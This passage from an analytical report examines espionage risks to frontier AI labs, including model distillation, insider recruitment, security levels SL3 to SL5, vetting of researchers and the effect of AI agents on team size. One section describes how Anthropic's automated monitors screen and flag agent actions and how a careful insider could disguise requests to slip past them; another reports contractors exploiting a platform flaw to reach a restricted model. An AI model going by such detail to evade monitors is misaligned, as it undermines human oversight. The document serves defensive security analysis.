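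OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The company has not published its grounds for that belief. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was not doing enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him and disputed his account of its security.

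In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group known as SweetSpecter had sent emails with malicious software attached to its employees' personal and work accounts. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI said that the emails to work accounts never arrived and that the attempt failed.

Many other disputes over AI secrets involve no known foreign state. OpenAI and Apple have fought in court over claims that departing employees took confidential files, and Elon Musk's xAI sued an engineer who left for OpenAI. An employee who copies files before moving to a rival behaves much like one who copies them for an intelligence service, so a security team that discovers the theft may not know whether a foreign state is involved.

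### Copying a model by asking it questions

A foreign company can acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, without entering the developer's offices or networks. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers to a large number of questions. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can distill another company's model by opening customer accounts and asking it questions, though the developer's terms may forbid this.

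In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI said that AI companies based in China were using distillation against American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). In February of that year, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

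If each exchange contained 4 kilobytes of text (an assumed figure), the whole collection would total 64 gigabytes, about 6 per cent of the size of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. The data would also leave the company as ordinary answers to paying customers, so limits on outgoing data would do little to stop it. The company would have to notice suspicious patterns in the accounts or the questions.

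Distillation does not give the student model the teacher model's weights, and the teacher's answers show only part of how its developers trained it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has compared distillation to copying a classmate's homework, which can never earn a higher mark than the original. The comparison is too reassuring, because a company can learn from several teacher models and add its own research. China rejects the American accusations and calls distillation a common practice in the AI sector.

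Distillation is therefore poor evidence that Chinese spies work at American companies. If anything, it reduces a foreign developer's need for spies. A small secret project without customers is almost immune to distillation because outsiders can't query its model, so a state that wanted the project's capabilities would have to get them another way.

### Warnings to staff and a 90 per cent claim

AI companies have begun to warn employees about recruitment methods familiar from older espionage cases. The Wall Street Journal article in Mint describes an OpenAI training scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground, asks about work, and turns out to be a spy. Other warnings cover offers of money, eavesdropping in cafés and seduction. OpenAI also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards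 in case somebody has compromised the cleaners. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

The article does not say whether anyone approached an employee at a playground, so the story is better evidence of what OpenAI fears than of what has happened. Some of the experts quoted about the threat also have a commercial interest in it. Randy Watt, who claimed that catching one person "means there are half a dozen out there", runs a firm that does threat assessments for companies.

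Espionage suspicions also extend to companies that supply AI laboratories. American intelligence agencies believe that a businesswoman close to Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, had contact with a Chinese intelligence officer, according to CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S*. CBS found no indication that she passed on information of significant value. Huang told lawmakers on 1 December that he did not believe she was a spy, and nobody has accused him of a crime.

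Jacob Coxon has made the boldest public claim, that China already has spies at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He spent three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026, and he made the claim to the podcaster Patrick Bet-David the following month. He said he was "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He offered no public evidence. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim truly irresponsible, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing the South China Morning Post.

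Coxon's figure of 90 per cent is easy to reach without inside knowledge. If each employee has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a source, the headcount formula gives 90 per cent for a company of 2,300 people, but only 2 per cent if the chance is one in 100,000. The figure could be a reasonable guess for large, fast-growing companies with light vetting, but it depends almost entirely on a rate that nobody knows. For a team of thirty, even the higher rate gives just 3 per cent.

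Coxon went further and said that China could take the companies' advances at any time, but having a spy inside a company does not necessarily mean having that access. Alfozan worked at OpenAI for over a year and allegedly still had to hide a recorder to hear its executives' discussions.

Triolo's objection matters partly because suspicion falls on researchers from China. They make up 38 per cent of the top AI specialists working in the United States, slightly more than Americans do, according to a MacroPolo estimate cited by Antena 3. The estimate covers American institutions in general, so it does not give the share at either company. But if a laboratory employed 500 Chinese researchers and one was a spy (invented figures), treating them all as suspects would wrong 499 people and might drive some of them to work for a rival state.

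### Chinese AI companies as targets

China appears to worry about losing its own AI secrets. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that America might detain an executive and use the case in negotiations. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding their passports.

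Travel limits make it harder for foreign intelligence services to befriend staff, but an employee who resents losing a passport may be more willing to volunteer online as a source. Outsiders can also guess from the limits which companies the state considers most important.

The CIA has openly asked for Chinese volunteers. In October 2024 it published instructions in Mandarin on how to contact it securely, and in May 2025 it released two Mandarin videos that encouraged Communist Party officials to get in touch. Neither appeal was specifically about AI, but an engineer at a Chinese laboratory could follow the instructions, and a public appeal takes the CIA far less effort than approaching that engineer in person.

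No public case has established that the CIA or any other foreign service has a source in a Chinese AI company. This is weak evidence that there are none, because Chinese courts usually try espionage cases in secret and the Chinese press has much less freedom to report on them than the American press does.

### No confirmed theft of weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light in the following year. Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the files publicly online.

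The lack of a confirmed theft is a modest reason to think that no foreign company has released a stolen model under its own name. Outsiders could have compared such a model's answers with the original's, and the victim could have looked for more direct evidence. A government that ran a stolen model only on its own closed network would leave much less to find.

The lack of public reports of a penetration is stronger evidence against one if a successful penetration would probably have become public by now. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a foreign service has penetrated a particular company. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to 47 per cent if 90 per cent of such operations would still be secret, but to 17 per cent if just 20 per cent would be.

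The earlier cases suggest that the first assumption is closer to the truth for a competent service. Investigators took about five years to trace some of Fuchs's spying and almost nine to arrest Ames, whereas ChatGPT has been public for only four. OpenAI also kept a 2023 intrusion into its systems from the public for more than a year, and Google missed most of Ding's copying as it happened, although he used Google's own cloud service.

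## What would it take to keep a leading state service out?

Outsiders cannot tell whether a foreign service has already penetrated a leading AI company, but security specialists can judge how hard the company would be to penetrate. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and employees acting alone. Stopping most operations by a leading state would require SL4 or SL5, which would change where researchers work, whom they can talk to and how quickly they can test ideas.

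### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The newspaper's rating came from two unnamed people, but one expert gave a similar view under her own name. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought somebody should require the companies to do a lot more.

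Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports. Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, as well as cooperation between industry and government. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

Anthropic had already admitted much of this in its August risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, the company aims its protections at criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but excludes sophisticated insiders and states that can combine several unknown software flaws into one attack. Excluding sophisticated insiders could explain a rating slightly below SL3. Anthropic added that no frontier developer yet meets the higher standard.

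The risk report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful accounts. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten. This is sensible because the caveats would help an attacker, but it leaves outsiders little basis for judging how well the controls work.

A foreign service could also start with Anthropic's suppliers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside firms, had access to its models through platforms for collecting human feedback. In April 2026, some contractors exploited a flaw in one platform to get a key to Mythos Preview, a restricted model, and had access to it for about two weeks. They did not get the weights, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes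 of learning about the breach. A service would still find it much easier to place somebody at one of these firms than at Anthropic.

Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and its efforts to stop distillation make stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

OpenAI has been tightening its security since 2024. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report, describes a policy called "information tenting". Staff who worked on the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the Strawberry "tent" before discussing the model in a shared space. The company also moved much of its technology onto computers with no internet connection and installed fingerprint readers on some rooms. Despite these measures, somebody hid a recorder in an executive conference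 room in September 2026.

### What the top levels add

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed plan for the top level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a non-profit task force whose technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. They acknowledge OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, who do not necessarily endorse every measure. The document is a preliminary draft that mainly covers measures a company would have to start years in advance.

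Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a matching list for algorithmic insights. The table combines the two.

| Area | ISL4 | ISL5 and the SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | soundproof, radio-shielded rooms without wireless internet | windowless enclosures that follow US rules for rooms holding secret intelligence |
| Networks | isolated production systems for work on secret techniques | an isolated research network, with weights in separate inner enclaves |
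| Staff | surveillance for insider risk; duty to report relationships | government clearance or an equivalent |
| Compartments | cryptographic barriers | nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments |
| Suppliers | independent checks on hardware | separate purchasing channels for different compartments |
| Travel and remote work | strict rules on foreign travel; remote work only from approved fixed places | restricted travel, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site |

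ISL4 would already feel strange to most AI researchers. Security staff would review their publications and social media, search them as they left the workspace, and forbid AI coding assistants that run on third-party computers. At ISL5, the rules allow no exceptions, even when systems have failed and work has stopped.

### Closing the network

Isolating the network is the main defence against computer intrusion. Thiergart and colleagues give the SL5 network no connection to the outside world and put the weights in "Weight Enclaves" inside it. Each enclave physically limits how much data can leave, and this limit is meant to hold even if every other defence fails. Anything larger has to be carried out on an encrypted storage device.

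An intruder would therefore need a person or a contaminated device both to get in and to get the weights out. Stuxnet shows that a determined service can find such a person. But a service that has to send someone into the building can make far fewer attempts than one that attacks over the internet from abroad, and it risks losing that person each time.

Enclaves slow research considerably, because researchers can't write and run code interactively inside them. Every program must first be tested and cryptographically signed, so someone who tries twenty small changes in an afternoon would have to submit twenty programs. Thiergart and colleagues reduce the delay by letting researchers run unreviewed code in confined areas of the wider SL5 network, where it cannot access the weights directly.

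Training across several sites may become impossible. Two sites that normally combined their results every ten seconds (an assumed figure) would do so 8,640 times a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative alternative, training that needs only one exchange a day by courier. Nobody knows whether a frontier model trained that way would be competitive.

The secure sites can still exchange smaller amounts of data over encrypted links, with two encryption devices from different suppliers at each end in case one has a weakness. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether even this is enough against a state. The US National Security Agency gave more reason for doubt in December 2026, when it warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. American officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. But a foreign service could record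 the traffic now and read it once it learned how, which would expose any technique that was still useful by then.

### Walls, windows and radio signals

Shielded rooms protect against microphones, telescopes and stray signals. The SL5 Standard calls for continuous walls, floors and ceilings that muffle speech, no windows unless safety rules require them, and only wired equipment. The racks that hold the weights need a further 100 decibels of shielding, which reduces the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion.

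Much of this matters more for protecting insights than for protecting weights, which are too large to steal by eavesdropping. Thiergart and colleagues therefore let a company choose which of the government's building rules to follow, depending on whether it wants to protect only its weights and encryption keys or its techniques as well.

Some of the conventional cybersecurity specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues questioned whether shielding and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, while most of the experts from the intelligence world considered them essential. Each group may be generalising from the attacks it has seen. The intelligence specialists probably know more about how states eavesdrop, and much of what they know is secret. The recorder at OpenAI is also weak evidence for their view, although shielding only helps against a recorder that transmits. Finding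 one that stores its recordings requires searching the room and the people leaving it.

### Watching the people inside

Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form for American security clearance applicants, and the company checks the answers against sources it can lawfully consult. People in the top two levels also face interviews, as do their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

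The staff rules target the slow approach that recruiters prefer. From the third level up, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside jobs. James Fondren wrote papers for pay for a Chinese contact before and after he regained his clearance. He would have broken such a rule or had to lie about his second income. At the fourth level, employees must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth they face restrictions after leaving the company. These rules also cut researchers off from conferences and from colleagues at other institutions, where many of their ideas come from.

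Only people at the fifth level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Keeping two people in one such room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, more than eight full-time jobs. A company of thousands could staff this easily, but a team of twenty would have to grow by adding guards or operators with the same clearance.

The two-person rule makes copying weights much harder. If one person in 200 is a human source, a team of twenty has a 10 per cent chance of including at least one but only a 0.4 per cent chance of including two. The second figure assumes that sources are independent, which would be wrong if one recruited the other, as Marta Velazquez recruited Ana Montes. The rule does not stop a researcher from remembering a technique and describing it to someone outside work.

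Thiergart and colleagues admit that vetting by a private company is "inherently limited". A company can check court records and call former employers, but it generally cannot search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant's old friend works for a foreign service. One of their three main open questions is whether companies can overcome this limit without the government's help.

### Checking the suppliers

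A service that can't reach the staff or the network may tamper with something the project buys. The SL5 Standard requires companies to check components for counterfeiting and tampering, use more than one supplier where possible, and impose the same duties on their suppliers' suppliers. ISL5 goes further by using separate purchasing channels for different compartments, so that one corrupted supplier cannot affect them all. This is hard to do with AI chips because very few companies make the best ones.

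The chips also need protections that today's chips only partly provide. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to keep other software out of their memory, and the usual commercial security guarantees don't cover attacks by someone who can physically handle the chip. Designers must add stronger protections before a chip goes into production, so a project that first asks for them in 2027 will have to wait years or use whatever chips it can buy.

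Thiergart and colleagues treat training data as another supply that an adversary could tamper with. They require the company to hold all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it and people have reviewed doubtful items. Researchers would have to wait for data they can now download in minutes. The screening may not work, since Thiergart and colleagues consider the best current methods insufficient against a sophisticated adversary.

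### Would it be ready in time?

The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that hardened buildings, cleared staff and separate suppliers can take years to arrange.

Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, including research on AI itself, as soon as early 2027. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, aims for major hardening of its internal systems by 1 July 2027. If these dates are right, the company will have models that a leading state would badly want for at least a year before SL5 is available. Anthropic is guessing about its progress, and the models may arrive later.

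The roadmap also records that in May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and that it delayed a project to test them so that the same people could work on ordinary hardening first. By October it had built prototype environments and was running work in them to measure how much productivity was lost, but it had not concentrated on physical security to match. It has not published the results, so outsiders do not know how much isolation slows research.

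Those figures would help to settle the main disagreement among the experts at RAND's workshop, which was over whether strong security was worth the expense. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the experts who wanted strong security generally accepted that it was expensive, and those who worried about the expense generally accepted that the threat was real.

Suppose strict security slowed a project by a fifth (an invented figure) for two years. The project would make 1.6 years' worth of progress in that time, a loss of almost five months. On the figures given earlier, a rival one year behind would save about the same time by stealing every technique once. So even if the security worked perfectly, the project would lose about as much of its lead to the slowdown as it would have lost to the theft. Strict security is much more worthwhile if it keeps out a source who would otherwise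 stay for years, or if the rival would use stolen weights to do serious harm.

### Moving the researchers to a closed site

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who complained to its board about security, has made the best-known case for a government project. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the American government would take charge of some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028 and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location. He argued that no start-up could defend itself against the full effort of a state, and that only a government has the experience and powers to do so. Researchers would work in shielded rooms and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

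*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the American government, drew on interviews with intelligence officials, former special forces soldiers and data centre staff. It warned that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. It also reported that intruders had already stolen secrets from one American company's AI data centre. Gladstone withheld the details of both claims for security reasons, so readers have to take them largely on trust. The report's most practical warning was that owners may be unable to add top-level security to data centres now under construction once they are built.

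Aschenbrenner has good support for his claim that companies need the state's help. RAND reached a similar conclusion about SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues say the same about vetting. Gupta reports that Rosen wants AI companies to have access to classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Gekker and colleagues also recommend that governments share classified intelligence with AI laboratories and help pay for security that a company could not justify commercially. Several of them disclose that they work for a firm that sells security services to AI companies.

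The need for help doesn't show that everyone should move to a remote site. Thiergart and colleagues allow the SL5 network to cover several secure buildings, including offices in San Francisco. Researchers could work in a windowless room in the city each day and go home at night. A remote site would make it easier to notice strangers and harder for recruiters to meet staff by chance, but every foreign service would also know exactly where to look.

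Moving a few hundred people doesn't make them a small team either. If each of 300 people has a 1 in 200 chance of being a source, the chance of at least one source is 78 per cent. To reduce that to 10 per cent, the government's vetting would have to remove about 13 of every 14 people who would otherwise become sources. That would be hard, given how many sources in the historical cases had passed official checks.

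The most obvious objection to requiring clearances is delay. In 2024, the American government took roughly eight months on average to grant a first top secret clearance. It could move faster for a few hundred important people and let some start work under restrictions, as Thiergart and colleagues allow. But British officials were under similar pressure to hurry when they cleared Klaus Fuchs, who went on to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

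Some researchers would refuse to move. Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that Meta offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of up to nine figures in 2025, which a government could hardly match. To use invented numbers, if 60 of 300 researchers stayed behind, the project would lose a fifth of its researchers, and 60 people who knew its recent techniques would be outside its protection. A foreign service would have good reason to contact them. Patriotism or the chance to work on the most advanced systems might persuade many to move, as it did in the 1940s, but recruiting would be harder without a war.

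A closed site would also have fewer independent observers. Anthropic has promised to embed outside evaluators, who would see more of its models and internal information than outsiders normally do. A government could clear such evaluators for a secret site, but it would choose them and could classify their findings. An employee who saw something dangerous would risk prison by telling a journalist. Davidson and Hadshar, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), worry that a single project would concentrate too much power in a few hands. They also doubt that it would clearly be more secure, since one project is easier to defend but is a more valuable target.

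American agencies have lost major secrets of their own. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders, whom officials linked to China, had taken background investigation records covering 21.5 million people. The records included completed SF-86 forms, which list an applicant's relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past troubles. This information is extremely useful to a foreign service looking for people to recruit. An AI company that collects "Private SF-86" forms will hold a smaller set of the same kind of information and will have to guard it about as closely as the weights.

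The CIA suffered a theft similar to a theft of model weights. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a programmer in its hacking unit, copied at least 180 gigabytes of secret material and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, enough for 34 copies of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. WikiLeaks began publishing it the next year. An internal task force found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that the unit had no effective controls on removable storage. The task force admitted that if the thief had quietly given the material to a foreign state, the CIA might still not have known.

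Schulte's unit had cleared staff in a guarded government building, which is most of what a closed AI site would offer. It lacked routine controls that Anthropic says it has, such as requiring a second person's approval for access. These cases suggest that a project should judge a site by its controls rather than by who owns it. They are not good evidence that governments are worse at security than companies, because official investigations often become public and company ones seldom do.

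### Researchers born in China

A government project would immediately have a staffing problem, because American security clearances are normally limited to citizens. The limited exceptions for foreigners do not cover top secret material. Under the ordinary rules, a closed site would exclude British and Canadian researchers as well as Chinese ones, although naturalised citizens could apply.

The fiercest argument is about people from China, whom American AI companies could hardly do without. They make up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions, according to the MacroPolo estimate cited earlier. That estimate classifies people by where they took their first degree, so it includes some who are now American citizens. The share can be higher on an elite team. Seven of the 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named when he announced Meta's superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were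 born in China, according to the New York Times.

The security case for treating Chinese researchers differently applies even to loyal ones, because the Chinese state can coerce them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the authorities can put pressure on a researcher's parents in Shanghai much more easily than on parents in Ohio. The US Justice Department also says that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That figure is a share of prosecutions, and the share of Chinese researchers who spy could be tiny even if every known spy worked for China.

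To see what exclusion might achieve, suppose a project has 300 researchers, of whom 114 (38 per cent) were born in China. Suppose also that one in 200 of these is a source, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. Both rates are invented, and nobody has demonstrated the fivefold difference they assume.

| Policy | Researchers | Chance of at least one source |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everybody | 300 | 53% |
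| Exclude the 114 | 186 | 17% |
| Exclude the 114 and replace them | 300 | 26% |
| Vet everybody, removing two-thirds of the sources | 300, less anyone wrongly rejected | 22% |

On these assumptions, excluding the Chinese-born researchers reduces the risk, but it removes more than a third of the team, nearly all of them loyal. Good individual vetting reduces the risk about as much and keeps most of the people. If the Chinese-born researchers are no more likely to spy than the rest, replacing them does not reduce the risk at all. The table also holds the other researchers' rate of spying fixed, but a service that knew the project had no Chinese-born staff would put more effort into recruiting Americans. A rule about birthplace would not keep out American-born spies such as Aldrich Ames.

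From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and that only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese funding or jobs. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, partly because some cases were still pending and some defendants were out of reach in China.

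Some of the cases against academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. The Justice Department ended the initiative a month later. It said it had found no evidence that prejudice drove the prosecutions, but accepted that grouping them under China's name had created a harmful impression of bias.

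The initiative frightened many scientists who had done nothing wrong. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and those who think about leaving may never leave. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 still did.

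The few who leave can matter a great deal. Qian Xuesen helped found America's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist links. The government kept him under restrictions for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the development of its first missiles. Historians still argue about his politics, but in trying to prevent a possible leak, the United States gave its rival an expert and all his tacit knowledge.

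The main alternative is to vet each person, as American clearance rules already do for citizens. Investigators have to ask how close somebody is to relatives abroad, whether those relatives have ties to a foreign government, and how strong the person's ties to the United States are. Gekker and colleagues want a version adapted to AI work. Individual vetting also fits employment law, because an American company generally can't reject a citizen or permanent resident over national origin, though a government contract may require citizenship.

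Individual vetting is weakest for the people who cause the most concern. American investigators can't interview people in Beijing or trust a Chinese police record. Similarly, nobody checked the eight years George Koval had spent in the Soviet Union. A project could require everybody to have, say, ten years of history that investigators can verify. This would admit a Chinese-born researcher who came to America for a doctorate in 2014, and keep out an American who had spent most of the past decade somewhere investigators could not go. Newer arrivals could work on less sensitive problems until they met the requirement.

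## Do AI agents make the human team smaller and safer?

Thorough vetting is easier with fewer people to vet. AI agents can write code, run experiments and carry out other long tasks with little supervision, so they might let a project manage with a smaller staff. Agents were doing much of the work at Anthropic by autumn 2026. But the company's workforce was also growing fast, and its published figures do not show that fewer people knew its secrets.

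### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative, partly because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines. According to the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, as described in Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the share passed 90 per cent in September. The prospectus does not define a "contribution" to the code, so the two figures may not be comparable. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that no independent party has verified several of its internal measurements.

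Both figures measure who wrote the code, not who can read it. An engineer who once coded a secret training technique by hand may now explain it to Claude and check the result, but that engineer still knows the technique and would be just as useful to a foreign service.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the share at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude did not yet work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured, so some people still knew what the agents were working on.

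METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from August to October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to using AI in research and development. But Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements for their own work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, because it might help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

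Anthropic's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. If agents let 100 people do the work of 1,000, as Anthropic thinks they increasingly can, a company may prefer to keep its 1,000 people and do ten times as much. But the staff total includes salespeople and office workers, so it doesn't show how many people have access to the secrets.

### What a smaller team would gain

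Suppose a project replaced 1,000 people with 100 people and their agents. The table assumes, as before, that each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a human source and that a source passes on everything in their compartment.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one source | Average share of secrets lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 50 compartments of 20 | 99% | 10% |
| 100 people, five compartments of 20 | 39% | 10% |
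| 100 people, 50 compartments of 2 | 39% | 1% |

Cutting staff makes a spy less likely, but as in the earlier comparison, it lowers the average loss only if fewer people know each secret. In the second row, each person steers ten times as much work, so one spy can give away ten times as much. The third row is much better, but agents would have to replace 18 of the 20 people in every compartment. The remaining two would have only each other and their agents to catch mistakes, and if one resigned, only one person would understand the work.

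Automation may also change whom a project hires. The share of junior people among Anthropic's technical recruits has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Experienced recruits have a longer history for investigators to check, but they also tend to know more, and a foreign service has had more time to get to know them.

### Logs and investigations

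An agent can leave a much fuller record of its work than a person does. Anthropic passes every action by its agents through an automated monitor before it takes effect. Mint reports that in August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system reviews agents' past actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

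The monitors watch agents rather than employees, but agents act on employees' instructions, so similar logs could show that an employee had asked an agent to collect techniques unrelated to their job. Google, by comparison, missed most of Linwei Ding's copying while it was happening. A careful insider would make each request look like ordinary research, and because only one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person, those requests might well go unnoticed.

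As with the polygraph, a small team could investigate a larger share of its alarms. Suppose each employee makes 100 requests a day to an assistant, and a check wrongly flags one request in 10,000 (invented figures). A company of 5,000 would have 50 false alarms a day, while a team of thirty would have about one every three days.

AI can also help after security staff find something suspicious. OpenAI says it used its models to understand the recorder hidden in its conference room and work out where it came from. The models did not find the recorder, which turned up in a security sweep, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. Adam Pilton, a cybersecurity adviser quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI's spy device investigation faces expert skepticism*, thinks a person did the key investigative work and OpenAI had a marketing interest in crediting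 its models. Pilton was judging from outside, but OpenAI has given little detail that would settle the matter.

The suspect's own use of AI may have left better evidence. Investigators allege that a chatbot account associated with Abdulrahman Alfozan's wife asked how to build and conceal a recorder, and that some of the questions included an identifier unique to the recorder OpenAI found. A spy who asked a knowledgeable friend instead would leave no written record, although the friend might report the conversation.

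Faster analysis would not have prevented some of the worst delays in earlier cases. An AI system could have gone through Aldrich Ames's bank records in minutes, but only if somebody at the CIA had taken over the abandoned inquiry.

Automation may also give colleagues fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. One Anthropic employee, quoted in *When AI builds itself*, used to ask colleagues for small favours, such as help running a script. Claude is faster, the employee said, but "each of these is a lost bid for human collaboration". Researchers who spend the day directing agents may not notice that a colleague has become secretive or unhappy.

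### An assistant that can read everything

A company might give its staff an AI assistant that can search all of the company's internal documents. A researcher asks it why her training run keeps failing, and it finds the answer in a file from a compartment she is not cleared for. If the assistant checks only its own permissions, not hers, it gives her the answer, and she may not realise it is secret. This danger follows from how such assistants work, whether or not a leak of this kind has been documented.

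One remedy is to let the assistant read only what the person asking may read, but this is not enough if the company has also trained the assistant on its internal documents. The model's weights then mix what it learned from those documents, and there is no reliable way to separate it by who may see it. A stricter company could run a separate assistant in each compartment, but none of them could spot connections between compartments, which is one of the most useful things a research assistant could do.

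Agents could also make compartments more practical for a small team, which may have nobody to spare for writing the summaries that RAND's stricter rules require. An agent could write a summary in seconds, but it would have to read the secret material first. An agent that did this for every compartment would have the overall view that compartments are meant to deny to any one person, and so would anybody who could read its logs.

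Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe compartmentalisation as a way to reduce both the number of people with complete knowledge and the number of devices that hold insights. Agents might reduce the number of people but increase the number of devices, because a secret could end up in an agent's instructions, its working files and the monitor's records.

An insider with a capable assistant can also search far more material than one without. A person who reads 50 documents a day would need 1,000 working days to read a project's 50,000 documents. An assistant might need a few hours to produce a ten-page summary of the most valuable techniques. Limits on outgoing data would hardly delay a file that short.

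Someone with access to the assistant could also use it to learn which methods worked and which ones the team had abandoned. Until now, a service has needed a source who understood the research to answer such questions. An administrator with broad access to the assistant might be able to get the answers without understanding the research, so a service could have more potential recruits even if the number of researchers fell.

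The boundary between researchers and other staff is already blurring. Business Today reports that managers at Anthropic now make twice as many code changes as before, and that other non-engineers increasingly write and deploy code. Agents there spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to decide, approve or reply. A company that wants to reduce this waiting will be tempted to give agents wider permissions.

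An AI assistant may even help someone find information that nobody has classified as secret. Alfozan's alleged search for important meeting rooms may be an example, but accounts differ on whether he used an AI assistant. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* refers to AI chatbots, while Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) mentions only a "productivity tool".

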